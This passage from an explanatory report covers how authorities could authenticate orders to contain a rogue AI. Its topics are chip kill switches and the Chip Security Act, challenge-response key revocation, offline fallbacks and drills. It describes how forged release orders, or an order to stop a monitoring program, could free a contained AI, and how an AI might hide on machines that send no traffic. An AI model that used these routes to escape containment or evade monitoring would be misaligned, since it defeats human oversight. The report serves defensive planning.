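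A forger could also disguise an order to release an AI as an order to stop something. An order to shut down a faulty monitoring program sounds cautious, but the program may be what is keeping the AI contained. Staff have to classify an order by its effect, and anything that loosens a restriction should go through the stricter process.

### The argument over kill switches

A kill switch built into chips could let one command disable hardware anywhere in the world. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the most powerful AI chips. According to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

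Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied this and argued that nobody should build such a switch. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. He called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. His main precedent was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He accepted remote controls that a product's owner chooses and can turn off, such as remote erasing of a lost phone.

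The objection is strong where forgery is concerned. A cloud provider's engineer can doubt an order and call the agency, but a chip would carry out any command that passed its check. A forger who could pass that check might disable thousands of companies' computers at once. Requiring three signatures would make the command harder to forge, but it would not help if a flaw in the chip let an attacker skip the signature check. Engineers cannot always repair such a flaw in hardware that customers have already installed. The objection is much weaker against orders to cloud providers, which can already disconnect their own machines.

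Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that the company saw these customers' distrust as a threat to its market share. This may help explain why Nvidia also resisted milder measures, though it doesn't make Reber's technical argument wrong.

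The best known of those is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, agrees with Nvidia about kill switches but replies that the bill expressly says it does not require them. One way to comply is to time a signal to a chip, which locates it to within about 50 miles. The group says Nvidia could add this through a software update that could not turn the chip off. It also points out that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chips end up.

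The reply addresses the bill that the group supports, but it does not defend kill switches against Nvidia's objection. It also leaves open whether Congress might want one later. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would also require officials to assess whether chips need further controls, possibly including a kill switch.

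Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans to go beyond it by proposing that every advanced chip verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Officials could then stop a chip by withholding its licence. A forger who got into the licensing system could also withhold licences, or issue one to a chip that officials wanted to stop. An attacker who only knocked the system offline might still keep legitimate chips from connecting.

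By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Nvidia had by then announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. The company said in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Reliable location data would help officials work out which country's authorities could order a machine's disconnection, though someone at the data centre would still have to carry out the order.

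### Grounds that anyone can test

Some messages need far fewer safeguards because the recipient can test the claim without trusting the sender. Suppose a stranger tells the agency's key office that he has found an approver's private key online. The office generates a long random number and asks him to sign it with the key. The number must be new so that he can't reuse a signature he has copied. If the approver's public key verifies his signature, he must be able to use the private key. Either he is the approver or the key has leaked, and the office should revoke it in both cases. He does not have to give his name or reveal the key.

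A thief would gain little from revoking a key he had stolen, because he could no longer use it. He could leave an approver unable to sign during a crisis, but if an order needs only three of five signatures, the other four approvers can still authorize it. The office must not let him register a replacement key, because being able to use the old one does not prove that he is the approver.

This works because the office can check the claim for itself, and because a leak is reason enough to revoke the key, as it was with Hugging Face's stolen credentials. A reviewer at a phone company can't check a claimed kidnapping the same way, since they cannot see the victim. Attack commands in a customer's account are not reason enough to act, because the customer may be investigating an attack.

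The provider can check only part of Order 17. It can see the 40 machines sending attack traffic to hospitals, but not whether an AI is behind it. It can reasonably cut off that traffic either way. The claim that 38 machines are clean is harder to test, because an AI may be hiding on a machine that is sending nothing. That is another reason to ask for more proof before a release than before a stop.

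### When email, telephones and logins may all be compromised

A forger who can't fake a signature might try to break the signing system, hoping the company will fall back on something weaker. Wyden's bill shows how hard it is to write a safe fallback. If one court's system failed, the Attorney General could confirm that an order was authentic and have someone deliver it in person with a certificate. To keep its legal protection for obeying the order, the company would have had to check on a Justice Department website whether the court's system was really down, then follow the department's instructions for verifying the papers.

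The fallback for a wider failure was looser. If the systems of at least five courts were down, the Chief Justice could suspend the signature requirement for up to 30 days at a time, and the bill did not limit the suspension to the affected courts. A saboteur could have attacked five small courts in the hope of making unsigned orders acceptable across the country. The Chief Justice could have refused to suspend the requirement. Anyone who had obtained an unsigned order would also have had to supply a signed copy once the system was working again, but by then a forger could have obtained the data or had the website taken down.

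If an AI broke into a company, the staff might have no email, telephone or login they could trust. They would need a printed roster, and a computer that had never been online and already held the approvers' public keys. A courier could then bring a signed order on a memory stick, and an engineer could check it offline, though she might miss a recent revocation. The roster should include the courier's photograph, because a fraudster can also come in person with documents, as a man did when he got a Kolkata bank to release frozen money by bringing a letter.

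Officials and engineers could also exchange sealed lists of one-time codes in advance. An official calling by radio would read out the next code, which would then expire, so an eavesdropper could not reuse it. But someone who jammed the call after hearing the code could use it first. The code also would not protect the rest of the message, so the engineer would still have to read the list of machines back.

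A courier may take hours to arrive, so the provider's staff should have standing permission to disconnect machines briefly on their own evidence, without waiting for an order or having to authenticate one. They should not have the same permission to release anything. The restriction should stay in place until people who know each other can meet, unless it is endangering someone's life.

A drill would show whether these safeguards work. The agency could call its contacts at 3 a.m. and time how long they take to answer. It could also send the provider one genuine order and one fake to see whether staff can tell them apart. Drills should also include a release instruction, because staff who practise only shutdowns may check less carefully when the message is good news.

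No government or company appears to have published results from drills of shutdown orders, so there is no good public evidence of how many emergency contacts would answer. A small drill could easily miss outdated contact details. If one in ten telephone numbers were out of date, an agency that rang ten at random would miss the problem about a third of the time, compared with about 4 percent of the time if it rang 30.
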